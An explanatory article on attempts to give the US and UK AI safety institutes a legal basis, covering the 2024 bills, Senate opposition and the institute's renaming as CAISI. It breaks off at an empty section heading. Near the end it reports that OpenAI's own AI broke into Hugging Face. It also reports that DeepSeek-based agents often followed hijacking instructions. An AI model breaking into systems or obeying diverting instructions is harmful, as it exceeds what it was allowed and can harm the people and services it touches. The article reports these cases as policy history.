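# Attempts to give government AI safety institutes a statutory basis

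## What a statutory basis is, and how the two institutes began without one

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and researches better ways of testing them. The United States announced one on 1 November 2023. Britain launched its own the next day, at the close of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The British one was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Neither Congress nor Parliament passed a law to create them.

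A government can set up an institute quickly by executive decision, but the next administration can rename, redirect or close it the same way. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, warned of this risk to the American institute in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. Britain's technology secretary at the time announced the AI Security Institute in a speech (Kyle, 2025), and the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

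The usual proposed remedy is to codify the institute, which means writing an existing body into statute. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to codify CAISI, told a House hearing in 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to create a new agency, MeriTalk reported.

### Four meanings of "statutory footing"

A statutory basis, or in British usage a statutory footing, means that an Act of the legislature establishes a body or sets out its duties, powers or funding. People use the phrase for all four, though they are separate things.

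The plainest is legal existence. An Act creates the body, so a minister has to go back to the legislature to abolish it. Parliament created UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research, in the Higher Education and Research Act 2017. When a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT in July 2026, UKRI moved to a different department and kept its £9.22bn research budget, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Burnham could change UKRI's parent department, but he would have had to go back to Parliament to dissolve it.

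A statute can also fix a mission and duties. Since January 2021 American law has required NIST to support standards for testing AI training data for bias, whichever party runs the Commerce Department. (How hard a reluctant director works at it is another matter.)

Powers over companies, meaning the legal right to demand a model, a document or a test result, are a separate matter. A team can exercise such powers without being a legal entity. Britain's Investment Security Unit administers the National Security and Investment Act, under which ministers can block takeovers on security grounds (Penketh, *All change in government departments for the tech sector*). Burnham moved that unit from the Cabinet Office to the business department in the same July reshuffle. The Act gives its powers to ministers, so a prime minister can move the officials who do the work to another department.

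Finally, the law can set aside money for the body. Congress did this for the American institute for one year, putting $10 million into a fiscal year 2024 spending law specifically to establish it, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*.

Advocates and ministers switch between these meanings. In July 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and two partners sent the Senate Commerce Committee a letter from 50 groups asking for the US institute to have "a statutory basis". They argued that this would keep companies of all sizes involved in setting standards, which is a reason to put the institute's existence and mission in law but not to give it powers of compulsion. According to Radmore's summary in *Government responds on governance of AI*, the British government promised a Commons committee that it would put its institute on a statutory footing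 to "strengthen its role", which could mean almost anything on the list. A parliamentary question in July 2025 was narrower, asking whether the institute would get statutory powers. In the reply, *AI Security Institute*, the minister, Clark (2025), began from the position that existing regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use. *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, published by Brookings, separates two of the meanings by asking Congress to authorize the American institute permanently and, as a further request, to fund and staff it properly.

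An Act could give an institute a name and a mission but no budget and no power to make companies cooperate. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a 2026 assessment, found that the American centre had the right expertise but lacked money, authority and influence. Congress could provide money and authority, but influence with a president is much harder to legislate.

### The American institute and its borrowed authority

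On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies about AI. In section 4.1, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), he gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to produce several things:

- guidelines for developing safe AI systems, including a supplement on generative AI to NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI;
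- guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, with a focus on harmful abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- procedures for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and help in making test environments available.

Biden assigned that work to the Commerce Department and its standards agency, not to an institute. The department created the institute to help carry it out. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), published two days after the order, the department said the institute would support the responsibilities Biden had just assigned to it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose the institute's leaders herself. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House staff, where she had helped shape the order (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce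 Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, but Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that this did not undo the institute's creation. An executive order is a president's instruction to officials, who still need legal authority from Congress for what they do, and NIST already had some of that authority.

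NIST spelled out which authority it was using when it set up a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits to work with the institute. At the foot of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), an official notice, the agency cited its general functions, a law that lets federal laboratories sign research agreements with outsiders, and section 278h-1 of Title 15 of the US Code. (In May 2026 NIST took the words "Safety Institute" out of the consortium's name, and did that by notice too, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026).)

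Section 278h-1 is the closest thing to a statute that the institute had. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, lists things NIST "shall" do and things its director "may" do. NIST must advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI, and support work on a risk-management framework. The director may support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, on auditing mechanisms and on benchmarks, and, since a 2022 amendment, may set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail or come under attack. The work closest to what a safety institute does is therefore optional, and a director could lawfully start or stop it. The section mentions "institutes", but those are research institutes that another part of the same law supports with grants, and Congress wrote the section almost three years before anyone in the Commerce Department proposed a safety institute. The framework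 it describes is voluntary, and nothing in the section lets NIST force a company to hand over a model.

The 2023 arrangements placed some legal duties on AI companies, but not through the institute. In section 4.2 of his order, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The reports had to cover training plans, security measures for the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and red-team test results. Until the department set its own thresholds, the duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies could comply by submitting paperwork and did not have to give government testers access to their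 models.

The institute needed the companies' consent for access to their models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for access to their major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. No law obliged either company to sign. The renamed centre still uses voluntary agreements with developers, which SSTI, an organisation that follows science and technology policy, lists among the centre's tasks in its summary of the Commerce Department's announcement of the change.

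### The British institute, a unit inside a ministry

Britain's institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce within months. In a progress report that September, the government described it as a "startup inside government". On 2 November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The institute continued the taskforce's safety research and testing, while DSIT remained responsible for finding public-sector uses for AI and building national capability (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

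That week, the technology secretary (Donelan, 2023) described "a more permanent structure" in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. In its press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government said the taskforce was going onto "a permanent footing". These were statements of intent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named no Act as the institute's basis in the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). That document is a command paper, which a government presents to Parliament without asking for a vote. The institute would receive the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed that much.

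This was all normal procedure, because a British minister does not need an Act of Parliament to open a new unit inside a department. The unit has no separate legal personality, and its staff are civil servants acting in the minister's name. They can hire people, buy computing time and sign agreements as long as Parliament has voted the department its budget. Prime ministers can also rearrange departments without an Act. In April 2026 Starmer moved the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for work against major threats to the country, from the Foreign Office to the Cabinet Office, and informed MPs in a written statement (Starmer, 2026). Three months later Burnham moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office too, a change described in the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.

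The founding paper said that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Its testing would depend on access to the companies' models. Earlier in 2023, leading developers had pledged to give the taskforce priority access, and the department said that it would seek the same for the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation.

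The British institute had even less basis in law than the American one, which could at least cite a section of the US Code about AI. But at the start the British institute had far more money. The Center for AI Policy complained that the United States had announced less funding than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore. A statutory basis is different from technical capacity, which is the staff, computing power, tools and model access that let a government do its own testing.

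### How bills advance and die in Congress

In American law, an authorization creates a programme, or permits spending on it up to a stated sum. An appropriation is a separate law that supplies the money, normally for one year. In section 278h-1, Congress authorized $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising each year to $85.18 million in 2024 and $93.7 million in 2025, the last year listed. Those figures are ceilings, and NIST could not spend any of the money until Congress appropriated it. The institute's $10 million was appropriated, but no authorizing law named the institute. Even the Center for AI Policy, which was campaigning for an authorization, described that $10 million as "authorized". Supporters of the institute who won an authorization bill would still have to fight for money every year.

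A bill normally goes first to the House or Senate committee that covers its subject. Bills about NIST go to the House Science Committee or the Senate Commerce Committee. If the committee approves the bill, the chamber's leadership decides whether it gets a full vote. In the Senate, an opponent can force supporters to find 60 of 100 votes. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Most bills never leave committee. Obernolte's CREATE AI Act, which would write a shared computing resource for AI researchers into law, went to committee in March 2025 and was still there when MeriTalk covered his plans for CAISI in 2026.

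Since floor time is scarce, members look for a bill that is going to pass anyway and attach their text to it. The favourite is the defence authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. NIST's AI mandate, section 278h-1, became law this way. It was part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the notes in the U.S. Code list as one division of a much larger public law, the defence bill for fiscal year 2021.

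Bills also expire if they are not enacted by the end of the two-year Congress in which they were introduced, however far they got. The sponsor then has to reintroduce the bill under a new number and start over in committee. Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a bill to make federal agencies use NIST's risk framework, H.R. 6936, which expired when the last Congress ended in January 2025. Lieu (2025) offered near-identical text as an amendment that August, and in May 2026 he brought it back as a new bill, Lieu (2026), *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The draft has the old number at its head and a blank for the new one. The same rule explains why, in February 2025, Obernolte was promising to reintroduce a bill on the US institute, as reported in Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), and why Senator Todd Young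 was holding back a reintroduction of his own, as reported in Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### How they advance and die in Parliament

In Britain the government controls most of the timetable in the House of Commons and usually has a majority there, so a bill's chances depend mainly on whether ministers want it. The best public clue to which bills they want is the King's Speech, which the monarch reads at the opening of each parliamentary session, usually about a year long. Ministers write the speech to list the laws they intend to bring forward. They can drop bills it mentions and introduce bills it omits, but an omission usually means they don't plan to introduce the bill that session. Late in 2023 the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted that the King's Speech had contained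 no AI bill and asked Donelan whether to expect one that session, and she said no.

A government bill goes through a debate on its principles, line-by-line scrutiny in committee and further votes, first in one House and then in the other, before it receives royal assent and becomes an Act. A backbench MP or a member of the Lords can introduce a private member's bill, which follows the same stages. These bills are much less likely to pass, and few do so without the government's help. The Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for them, and opponents can talk until the time runs out. Members often introduce them to get a minister to answer in public. An unfinished bill falls at the end of the session unless it is a government bill that the House has agreed to carry over into the next one. All unfinished bills fall when Parliament dissolves for a general election.

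## The 2024 bills in Congress and why neither became law

In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, S. 4178, and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497. Each bill would have codified the American institute. Neither got a floor vote, and both expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

### The Senate bill and its rewrite

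Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced S. 4178 on 18 April 2024 with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The other early sponsors were John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. By December the bill had nine sponsors (four Democrats, four Republicans and an independent), according to GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). One of the Democrats was Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, who decided which bills the Senate took up.

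Cantwell and Young rewrote the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* for the committee. The print of the bill (U.S. Congress, 2024) contains the April text followed by its replacement, and the two versions describe rather different institutes.

The April version would have given the under secretary of commerce who runs NIST a year to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and appoint its director. The director could have hired as many full-time employees as seemed appropriate, signed contracts, awarded grants, and accepted gifts from anyone except a foreign government. The institute's twenty functions would have included researching the safety of AI models, helping to run regular tests of their capabilities, and studying what happens when someone retrains a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own uses). It would also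 have written guidelines to help agencies track harm caused by AI.

The replacement had seven functions and no separate director. The director of NIST would have 90 days to set up the institute, and the institute's mission was to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. It could still assess systems itself, using public information or whatever companies volunteered. The April version had the institute carry out red-teaming with its partners, but the replacement only had it support red-teaming. The drafters also removed the word "safety" from the section that creates the institute, except in the names of the institute and its consortium, and replaced guidelines for "safe" development of AI with best practices for "reliable and secure" development.

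The rewritten bill would have given companies some protection by exempting material they considered confidential from freedom-of-information requests and letting only the company and the institute see it. Taken literally, this wording would have barred the institute from sharing such material even with national-security agencies, except in aggregated form with identifying details removed.

The new text would have gone into the NIST Act directly after section 278h-1, which the institute already relied on. In its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed out that the text required "the Director" to establish the institute without specifying which director. In the next section, the same word means the head of the National Science Foundation. A clause about Energy Department funding still mentions the "Director of the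 Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", a post that Cantwell and Young had just removed.

Much of S. 4178 had little to do with the institute. Cantwell and Young also proposed testbeds shared with the national laboratories, where developers could volunteer their models for testing, and alliances with like-minded governments on technical standards. Other provisions covered prize competitions, public datasets for training AI, and a non-profit foundation to support NIST. The bill allowed NIST to transfer up to $1.25 million a year to the foundation from money Congress had already authorized, but it didn't specify an amount for the institute.

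### The House bill

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9497 on 9 September 2024 with Ted Lieu and the two senior members of the House Science Committee, its Republican chair Frank Lucas and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren. Their bill did little except create the body, named the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. They dropped "safety" from the name nine months before the Trump administration did the same. But the word still appears throughout the U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), where the centre's purposes cover AI "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety". The senators had kept the word in the name but removed it from the duties.

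Some of the House bill's wording was less binding than it seemed. The under secretary would have had to establish the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so there was no duty if Congress provided no money. The bill also listed activities the centre "may" carry out, without requiring them. But it would have required the under secretary to support research on AI risks and assess how AI systems could endanger the economy or national security. It would also have given staff and outsiders a confidential way to report breaches of NIST's scientific-integrity rules, which might have partly protected a researcher whose superiors disliked a result.

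Under the most unusual clause, no federal, state, local or tribal agency could regulate a company using information the company had given NIST. This would make companies more willing to report dangerous flaws to the centre, but a regulator might have to discover the same flaw independently before acting on it.

The table compares the Senate text as the committee reported it with the House text as Obernolte introduced it.

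| | S. 4178 (Senate) | H.R. 9497 (House) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Place in government | Inside NIST | Under the Commerce under secretary who runs NIST |
| Head | No separate director | The under secretary or a designee |
| Deadline to set it up | 90 days | None, and only if Congress provides money |
| Main duties | Voluntary best practices; assessing AI systems; supporting red-teaming; methods for testing AI and detecting AI-generated content | Evaluating AI capabilities; measurement research; supporting voluntary standards; assessing economic and national-security risks |
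| Limits on regulation | No new enforcement powers | No new enforcement or regulatory powers; no compulsory data-sharing; no use of shared information to regulate the company that gave it |
| Hiring | Doubles NIST's quota of specially hired technical experts from 15 to 30 and extends the power to the end of 2035 | Extends the same power by two years |
| Authorized money | None for the institute | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
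| End date | None for the institute; seven years for the testbeds | Six years after enactment |

Both bills would have established the institute in law and given it a mission, but neither would have let it force a company to hand over a model. The House bill's $10 million matched what Congress had already appropriated for the institute in 2024, and the bill named a sum for only one of the six years it covered. It would also have extended NIST's special power to recruit experts outside the normal federal hiring process from 2027 to 2029, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). The Senate version of that power, with twice the places and an expiry date in 2035, may have been worth more than the House's money to a team competing with AI companies for staff.

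### Committee votes and letters

The Senate committee had planned to consider S. 4178 in May at a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it. It pulled the bill from the agenda, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) attributed repeated delays to policy disagreements and scheduling conflicts. The committee held the markup on 31 July, just before the Senate's August recess.

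Supporters used the last days before the Senate Commerce Committee's vote on the bill to show how broad their coalition was. On 29 July, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, sent congressional committee leaders a letter from more than 45 companies, universities and other groups. Gastfriend (2024), who co-founded ARI, announced it in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*. Amazon signed the letter, and OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft also endorsed the bill that week, Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances* reported. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* quotes the signatories' argument that other countries, friendly and hostile, were already developing metrics, definitions and standards for AI,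 and that the United States risked losing its lead if it had no institute of its own.

The committee approved the rewritten bill by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), so there is no count of the votes against it. It first considered amendments from Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, who had filed dozens, according to Axios. One, which had no co-sponsors, would have replaced the entire bill with a text that included a ten-year moratorium on regulations drawn from Biden's executive order or the AI Bill of Rights. Cruz also tried unsuccessfully to delete the section that established the institute. The committee voted 14 to 12, along party lines, to block his amendment rescinding the Biden order, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). Another failed amendment would have required agencies to get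 approval from both chambers before signing international agreements on AI policy. Young was the only Republican to vote against it.

Cruz won two changes, according to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024). The first gave the president seven days after enactment to forbid federal agencies from promoting any of thirteen ideas. Most concern race and sex, for instance the idea that one race is superior to another or that the United States is fundamentally racist. The last four concern AI. Agencies could no longer have recommended that developers design systems to avoid unequal effects on protected groups or check for such effects before release. This would have been hard to reconcile with NIST's existing duty to support standards for testing training data for bias.

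The second change, which Nextgov described as a ban on people linked to big technology companies working on AI policy, is probably Section 305 of the reported bill, though that section is much milder than a ban. It would require fellows, contractors and consultants doing AI work for an agency under the Act to certify that they would not perform functions reserved for government officials, and would require inspectors general to check every year who was paying them.

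The House committee moved much faster, approving H.R. 9497 with amendments by voice vote on 11 September, two days after Obernolte introduced it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Cohere, Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, among others.

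After committees in the House and Senate had each approved a bill, supporters appealed to congressional leaders. In October ITI and ARI (2024) wrote to Schumer, House Speaker Mike Johnson and the two minority leaders, Hakeem Jeffries and Mitch McConnell, asking them to prioritise a law authorising the institute's work before the end of that Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation named both bills when it announced the letter, without favouring either. The Center for AI Policy organised a separate letter from twelve organisations with the same deadline, described in its *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End*.

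Congressional leaders scheduled neither bill for a floor vote. Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the Senate on 18 December, twenty weeks after her committee had voted, and without the usual written report. It went onto the calendar as number 725, according to FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), and no further action followed. The Congressional Budget Office sent its cost estimate for the House bill, also on 18 December. AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists the September committee vote as that bill's last action.

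### Cruz's case against the institute

Cruz's opening statement at the July markup is the fullest account of the views of the bill's opponents. In his prepared remarks, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that entrepreneurs had built American AI without the government's help, and that some wealthy AI companies were now exaggerating the dangers of their own products. He called these dangers "all theoretical". He said the same companies placed former employees in the executive branch and Congress, where they helped write frameworks and bills, and then applauded the new bureaucracy that resulted. He called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to oversee it. He argued that it would protect large incumbents from competition and drive innovation to China.

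Senator Ted Cruz preferred narrow laws against specific harms, such as his own Take It Down Act, which targets people who publish fake explicit images and makes platforms remove them. The committee approved that bill the same day.

He was blunter about the institute itself, telling the committee that the bill would codify a "radical" institute "run by White House political officials and members of big tech", MeriTalk reported. He also attacked Biden's instructions to NIST, which he said put the agency in charge of guiding the standards others would use to regulate AI. He complained that the administration had promoted an agreement with Britain and other partners while giving Congress no specifics, and said "Washington bureaucrats" could use such agreements to bring in European rules indirectly.

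Cantwell answered that the agreements were not binding and that their purpose was to argue for American interests. The bill's text supports her on legal powers, since it rules out any new enforcement authority and makes model testing voluntary. But Cruz's argument does not depend on enforcement powers. If a NIST institute writes the voluntary standard with help from the biggest developers, and other agencies then base their own rules on it, smaller companies end up having to meet a standard their rivals helped write. He could also point out that the institute's first director had come from Biden's White House staff and that the companies he was worried about were publicly asking for the bill.

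Cruz's other complaints are less well supported. The text the committee reported does not require developers to carry out environmental impact assessments, although Nextgov said the bill would, and Cruz told the committee that this was a sure way to lose the race with China. The committee rejected his amendment to remove such a requirement. The bill also had support beyond large firms. Axios described a coalition of companies "big and small", and four Republican senators put their names to the bill.

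### What stopped them

The public record shows the votes, speeches and dates. Explanations of why the leaders of each chamber did not act on the bills are mostly inference, and much of the commentary from 2024 is prediction.

Those predictions were mainly about time. The day before the July markup, Axios warned that little time remained before the election. Two weeks after the markup, Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) called passage in that Congress unlikely because the committee had acted so late in an election year. The two law firms following the bills, Mintz and DLA Piper, both expected any success to come through a bill that had to pass by the end of the year. Mintz thought Schumer "probably" had this in mind, and DLA Piper pointed to the annual defence bill. That was a sensible guess, since NIST's existing AI mandate had become law that way. But both firms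 were writing in August, four months before Congress finished the defence bill, so their predictions are not evidence that anyone tried to add the institute to it. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 became law that December without authorizing the institute. Negotiators may have dropped the text from a draft, or it may never have been in one.

Lack of time also doesn't fully explain the outcome, because leaders find time for bills they want to pass. Schumer was a sponsor of S. 4178, controlled the Senate's agenda, and had welcomed the committee's vote, but he didn't bring the bill to the floor.

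Cruz is probably a large part of the reason the bill never got a floor vote. The Senate passes most minor bills by unanimous consent, which takes a few minutes but fails if a single senator objects. After an objection, the majority leader needs 60 votes and may have to use several days of floor time on one bill. Cruz had said that he would oppose the committee's AI bills unless the sponsors amended them before they reached the floor, according to the consultancy FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024). He was repeatedly outvoted in committee, but on the floor his objection alone could take up time that Schumer also needed for confirming judges and funding the government. This explanation is an inference from how the Senate works, but it fits both Cruz's threat and the absence of a vote.

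Cruz's opposition does not explain why the House failed to pass H.R. 9497, since he had no say there and Republicans were in charge. The committee's chair and its senior Democrat both supported the bill, and the committee had approved it by voice vote. The House often passes bills like that under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. The calendar was again part of the reason, as members left Washington in late September and came back only after the election. But they then had several weeks to pass the bill and did not.

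Republican hostility to the Biden order is a more likely cause there, although not all Republicans opposed the institute. The party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, which it said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. All twelve votes for Cruz's amendment to rescind the order came from Republicans. Yet Young voted against Cruz on foreign agreements, and the chief sponsor of the House bill was a Republican. Those members could distinguish the institute from the order, but many people could not. MeriTalk's article, for example, wrongly said that the order had established the institute. A member who believed this would have seen either bill as a way to make part of the order permanent.

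The election on 5 November made waiting more attractive. Trump won the presidency and Republicans won the Senate and kept the House, which put Cruz in line to chair the Commerce Committee in January. He now had no reason to bargain over a text he disliked, and House leaders had little reason to make a Biden-era office permanent before the new president had decided what he wanted from it. There is no direct evidence that anyone shelved a bill for this reason. The result also doesn't explain why the bills had stalled before the election. By election day, S. 4178 had been waiting for more than three months since its committee vote and had not reached the Senate calendar, and the House bill had been waiting for eight weeks.

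The differences between the two bills were probably the least important reason that neither became law, since neither passed its own chamber and the chambers never reached the point of having to agree on a text. Negotiators would have had to settle the name, the funding and the end date, and the House would have had to decide what to do with the Senate's testbeds, its prizes and Cruz's directive on race and sex. The directive could have been a serious problem for House Democrats, whose votes a two-thirds procedure might have required. But negotiators reconcile larger differences than these when both chambers want a law, and the companies and groups that wrote to the leaders in October were content with either version.

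Another difficulty was that nothing would visibly happen if Congress did not act. The institute already had staff, a budget and signed agreements with two leading developers. MeriTalk had warned in the summer that, without a law, it was in some doubt whether the institute would last beyond the end of the year, but no statute set a date for it to close. ITI and ARI told the leaders that the work was "already underway". This was meant to reassure them, but it also gave them a reason to deal with something else first. Cruz took over the Commerce Committee in January, and senators who wanted to try again would have to bring him a new bill, as some did in 2026.

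## The US institute under a new administration, 2025 and 2026

Both bills had failed, so the institute had no statutory basis when Donald Trump took office in January 2025. His administration could have closed it but kept it. Over the next two years, officials renamed it twice and rewrote its mission, and three directors left. It also gained access to models from more companies than it had under Biden. Its budget stayed at $10 million a year.

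### The first months

Three days after rescinding Biden's executive order, Trump signed his own, which revoked other AI policies he considered barriers to innovation and called for an action plan. The order's stated aim, in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". NIST could still do the optional safety research in section 278h-1, but no longer had presidential instructions to do so.

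Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in early February. She had come from Biden's White House staff, so the new administration would probably have replaced her anyway. Her staff faced a more serious threat. Later that month, news outlets reported that the administration planned to dismiss about 500 NIST employees, mostly people still in the probationary period at the start of a federal job, when they are much easier to fire. The institute was little more than a year old, so it was bound to have many recent hires. AI safety groups protested.

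The actual cuts were much smaller. In March, the press reported that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees. Neither figure is specific to the institute, so it is hard to tell how many of its own staff lost their jobs. Others may have left because they expected to be dismissed too.

### The 2025 renaming and the DeepSeek evaluation

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI, in June 2025. According to MeriTalk, officials said dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. But under its new mission statement, the centre kept much of the old testing work. It would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation that his department considered burdensome for American companies.

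According to the Financial Express article *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the centre describes its work as measuring the "demonstrable risks" of advanced systems. The phrase reads like an answer to Ted Cruz, who complained in 2024 that the dangers were "all theoretical".

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre more work on national security and Chinese AI. The centre was to work with American developers to evaluate their advanced models for national-security risks, and to look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in models from rival countries. It was also to study whether Chinese models' answers repeated Communist Party positions or were censored. The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk-management framework.

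In autumn 2025 the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models had alarmed American officials. Its staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of which they had helped to build. They also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with several steps. Agents using the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those using the leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

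This evaluation is the best public evidence that the centre's technical capacity survived the change of administration. An office that had lost its specialists could not have designed the tests, run them on seven models and interpreted the results. The evaluation is weaker evidence of the centre's independence or its access to companies' models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the centre could download them without asking anyone. The administration also had good reason to welcome a finding that Chinese models were worse than American ones. Publishing a finding that embarrassed an American developer would have been stronger evidence of independence.

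### Standards or testing

At a House hearing on the Action Plan on 14 January 2026, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Jay Obernolte said that the institute and the centre had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. He called the centre's model evaluations essential for the regulators of individual industries, who could draw on them when writing their own rules.

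The main witness was Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and one of three officials who signed the plan's introduction. He agreed that Congress should codify the centre, but he wanted it to have a narrower role. He wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he saw as what NIST is "really good at", because good standards would help many industries adopt AI.

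There is a reasonable case for Kratsios's advice. NIST has written technical standards for more than a century, and companies trust it partly because it does not regulate them. But an evaluator of advanced AI needs different staff and far more computing power than a standards office does, and has to keep retesting as new models come out. A centre that followed the advice strictly could lose the ability to test models itself, even if it kept its name and budget.

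By July Kratsios was putting more weight on testing. He told Obernolte at another hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the government had to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" to test and evaluate models, which was difficult because they could earn much more in the private sector. He may have changed his mind, or simply been answering a question about money. The hearing took place the week OpenAI disclosed that its own AI had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte cited the attack as proof that the centre's work was urgent.

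Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, and FedScoop reported that the centre had received the same amount in each of the previous two years. Obernolte's own bill to codify the centre would authorize only $20 million.

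### Three directors in four months

The centre's leadership was much less stable than its budget. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, as director and removed him within days. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was on bad terms with the administration that spring and summer. In June the Commerce Department, which oversees the centre, temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting the company after a dispute involving its models and the Pentagon, Financial Express reported.

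Burns's removal worsens the recruiting problem that Kratsios described. Most people who know how to evaluate the most advanced models have worked for one of the few companies that build them. If having worked for a particular company disqualifies a candidate, the government has fewer people to choose from, and which company is disqualifying may change with current events.

Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over later in April and resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the centre while he looked for a permanent one. He still held both jobs in November.

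### The order of 2 June 2026

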